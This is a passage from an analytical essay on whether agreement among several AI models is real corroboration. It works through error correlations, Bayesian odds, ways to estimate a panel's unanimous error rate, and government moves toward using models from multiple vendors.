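| Check | Right when panel is right | Right when panel is wrong | Odds if it agrees | Odds if it disagrees |
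|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth advisor, same photographs | 75% | 25% | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Better interpreter, same photographs | 95% | 5% | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Source that partly shares the cause | 72% | 50% | 13 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Source that does not share the cause | 70% | 70% | 21 to 1 | 3.9 to 1 |

The better interpreter is right 86% of the time overall, more often than any other check in the table, but is useless here because the nine votes have already shown what the photographs suggest.

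Whether a check is independent depends on why the panel might be wrong. If the partner has hidden missiles in tunnels, the office needs other evidence, such as records of fuel deliveries or an on-site inspection. Studying the same photographs in a different way might also work, such as looking for excavated soil instead of counting missiles. If the advisors all assume that this kind of missile can't be stored underground, the office needs someone whose background beliefs come from elsewhere, such as an engineer who has worked on similar sites. That engineer would be little help if the photographs showed no trace of the tunnels.

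AI advisors from different companies do not necessarily make independent errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 questions from RewardBench. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Among the study's six leading models, the average correlation was 0.42 between models from different providers and 0.40 among three Gemini models. Changing the style of the prompt made no measurable difference on RewardBench. Two versions of a smaller model that differed only in the random seed used for training had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39.

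Weaker, openly available models shared far fewer errors with the leading ones, with an average correlation of 0.07. But a low correlation doesn't make a model a good check. Suppose the office has one answer from a model that is right 92% of the time, which gives odds of 11.5 to 1 that the answer is right. A second model with the same accuracy and an error correlation of 0.56 raises the odds to about 19 to 1 if it agrees and lowers them to even if it disagrees. A model that is right 66% of the time, with a correlation of 0.07, raises them to about 17 to 1 if it agrees and lowers them to about 7 to 1 if it disagrees. These figures roughly match the study's averages. The stronger model is the more informative check whether it agrees or disagrees.

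The office can also weaken a good check by revealing the panel's answer first. Suppose an analyst who would otherwise be right 70% of the time accepts the panel's answer on half of all questions. Agreement then raises the odds to only 11.8 to 1, instead of 21 to 1. Disagreement still lowers them to 3.9 to 1, because the analyst disagrees only after making a separate judgment. This is the copying in Karge's leader model, with the panel as the leader.

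Models may be confident even when they share an error. In a small exploratory test, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models were wrong on six questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku were both wrong on 15 and chose the same wrong option on ten of them, about twice as often as expected from their usual preferences among the options. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, average confidence was high for both.

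### Estimating how often the whole panel is wrong

The 9 to 1 odds depend on knowing that the evidence is misleading 10% of the time. A real office would have to estimate how often its panel's unanimous answers are wrong. The direct method is to count the errors among the panel's past unanimous answers.

Suppose the office finds 30 such questions and the panel was right on all of them. If the true error rate is *s*, the chance of this result is (1 − *s*)³⁰, which falls to 5% when *s* is 9.5%. At 95% confidence, the office can rule out only rates above about 10%, so the panel's perfect record is still compatible with odds of about 9 to 1 that it is right. The office would need 59 questions without an error to rule out rates above 5%, and 299 to rule out rates above 1%. If the panel made one error in 30, the upper limit would rise to about 15%.

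The upper limit is a cautious figure, not a best guess. If the office initially considered every error rate from 0 to 100% equally plausible, then after 30 correct answers it should estimate a 1 in 32 chance that the next answer is wrong. An office with reason to expect more shared errors should use a higher figure.

In the office's example, all nine advisors agree on only 7.5% of questions, so the office would need about 400 past cases to collect thirty unanimous answers. If it also counted votes of eight to one and seven to two, which are almost as reliable here, it would need only about 50.

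A statistical model could reduce the amount of data needed. *LLMs as a Jury* calculates the rate of unanimous errors from the members' average accuracy *a*, their error correlation φ and how often their wrong answers coincide. On yes-or-no questions, wrong answers always coincide, and the formula for *n* members becomes

$$P(\text{all wrong})=\prod_{j=0}^{n-1}\frac{(1-a)k+j}{k+j},\qquad k=\frac{1}{\varphi}-1$$

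Across seven benchmarks, the full version of this formula differed from the observed rate by 0.9 percentage points on average. But it assumes that success rates follow a beta distribution, a smooth curve with no separate cluster of misleading questions. With the office's accuracy of 0.7 and correlation of 0.107, the formula predicts that all nine advisors are wrong on 17 questions in 10,000, and that the odds of a unanimous answer being right are about 69 to 1. The true figures in the example are 75 questions in 10,000 and 9 to 1.

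The office could also use a check of known accuracy to estimate the error rate without learning any correct answers. If the check is right with probability *c* and shares no errors with the panel, it agrees with a fraction *A* = (1 − *s*)*c* + *s*(1 − *c*) of the panel's unanimous answers. Solving for the error rate gives

$$s=\frac{c-A}{2c-1}$$

If the check is right 70% of the time and agrees with 66% of the unanimous answers, *s* is 0.04/0.4, or 10%. But with only 100 questions, the standard error is about 12 percentage points, so the estimate is very imprecise. A check that was right 95% of the time would reduce the standard error to about 4 points.

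### Why strategic questions are harder

Strategic questions seldom come in large, comparable sets. An office may have seen only a few disputes about missile limits, and the panel may get several questions about one dispute wrong for the same reason. If 30 past questions come from six disputes, and the panel is either right or wrong throughout each dispute, the office effectively has six observations. Even if the panel was right in all six, that rules out only error rates above 39%.

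The answers to past questions may also be wrong. If the partner hid its missiles and nobody found them, the office will have recorded that there was no breach and that the panel was right. If half of the panel's shared errors are never discovered, a true rate of 10% will look like 5%, and the odds will appear to be 19 to 1.

Models may also have seen the outcomes of past disputes in their training data. Spiro flagged 27% of his forecasting questions as probably leaked because all three models had given the correct outcome a probability above 95%. If an office's record contained the same share of remembered cases, and the panel was unanimously wrong on 10% of the rest, the measured rate of unanimous error would be 7.3%. The office can avoid this by recording the panel's answers to current questions and waiting for the outcomes, but at ten resolved questions a year it would need three years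 to collect 30.

Benchmarks have thousands of questions, but their results may not carry over to treaty disputes. In *LLMs as a Jury*, the share of questions on which all the models agreed on one wrong answer varied from zero to 14.3% from one benchmark to another. It was highest on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test where the majority was right less than half the time. It was zero on two mathematics competitions, but each had only 30 questions, so the true rates could have been as high as about 10%.

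Even when the correlation between models' errors is similar across tests, the rate of shared errors can differ widely. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the error correlation among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was 0.56 on RewardBench and 0.60 on PKU-SafeRLHF, a test about safe responses. The majority answer was right on 93% of questions in the first test and 68% in the second. The average accuracies and correlations imply that two of these models would both be wrong on about 5% of questions in the first test and 21% in the second.

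*Agreement Overstates Evidence* recommends using a small set of trusted examples to find shared mistakes and choose a voting method. With 100 labelled examples from each of eight datasets about factual accuracy, its selection procedure chose plain majority voting every time. Such a set can reveal common errors but is too small to measure rare ones. An office could add invented disputes in which some evidence is deliberately misleading, to test whether the advisors can recognise a deception. This would not show how often real partners attempt one.

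### What governments and research institutes have said

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave defence and intelligence agencies 120 days from 5 June to change their procurement so that they could quickly adopt advanced models "from multiple vendors". The memorandum criticises earlier governments for depending on single vendors, and requires safeguards against a company disabling or altering a system the military relies on. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the Department of War had already reached agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks.

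These measures protect the supply of AI models but don't ensure that the models' errors are independent. The memorandum doesn't instruct agencies to compare answers from different models. An agency could buy from all eight companies, give every model the same photographs, and still have no protection if the photographs are misleading. The memorandum does order standard methods for testing AI systems, which could include a measure of shared errors, but it doesn't require one.

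Intelligence agencies are also starting to use AI to check analysis. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) quotes Deputy Director Michael Ellis as saying that "AI co-workers" will be part of all the agency's analytic platforms within two years. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* says they will help draft assessments and verify findings, and reports Ellis's assurance that people will still make the important decisions. Neither article explains whether the same model would both draft and verify. If it did, the verification could repeat the errors in the draft.

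Amy McAuliffe, a visiting professor at the University of Notre Dame, spoke at an event covered in the University of Virginia's *Expert Panel Scrutinizes the Tradecraft Implications of AI*. She argued that the lessons American analysts learned from the intelligence failure in Iraq apply to AI, including the need to state confidence levels and acknowledge gaps in the evidence. She also warned that recency bias dominates AI models. If she is right and the models share this bias, asking more of them won't remove it.

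The Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that in a monoculture, "systemic failure presents as successful corroboration". An unusual case or a hostile prompt can make every AI agent fail at once, and a supervisor then sees several confident answers that all agree. In *Why consensus is not verification*, a Thomson Reuters article for executives, Engelland (2026) recommends designing groups of AI advisors to preserve disagreement and claims that agreement between models often signals shared blind spots. That claim goes too far as a general rule, because the nine judges were right much more often when unanimous than when they disagreed.

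### The case for using a panel

A panel quickly removes errors specific to individual models. Asking eight more models may take only minutes and, in the office's example, raises accuracy from 70% to 86%, while an inspection could take months to arrange.

*LLMs as a Jury* provides some evidence that different models add more than repeated answers from one. Qwen3-235B produced twelve solutions to each problem, and the study compared ways of choosing among them. On OlympiadBench, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the model's most common answer was right 65.4% of the time, while the answer favoured by a panel of four different models was right 72.6% of the time. The other models might have been better at these problems than Qwen3, but the panel still added 4.8 percentage points when DeepSeek-V3.2 produced the solutions. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, the gain over Qwen3's most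 common answer was only 2.6 points and could have been due to chance.

A panel also protects against one faulty model. If an update made one of the nine advisors wrong on every question, the panel's accuracy would fall from 86% to 80%, whereas an office that relied on that advisor alone would always be wrong. Buying from several vendors also protects against one of them withdrawing its service.

Disagreement within a panel is also useful because it shows which questions the majority is more likely to get wrong. In the example, the advisors split five to four on about 16% of questions, and the majority is right on only 70% of those. The office can identify these questions without knowing the correct answers and send them to an analyst. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that a second model's reaction to an answer can indicate whether the answer is correct.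 But the method needs the second model to be more reliable than the first. In one test where the two models were almost equally capable, the signal was worse than chance.

The office can get most of these benefits from a small panel. If three advisors agree with one another and with a separate check that is right 70% of the time, the odds that they are right are about 16 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 for nine advisors who agree about the same photographs.
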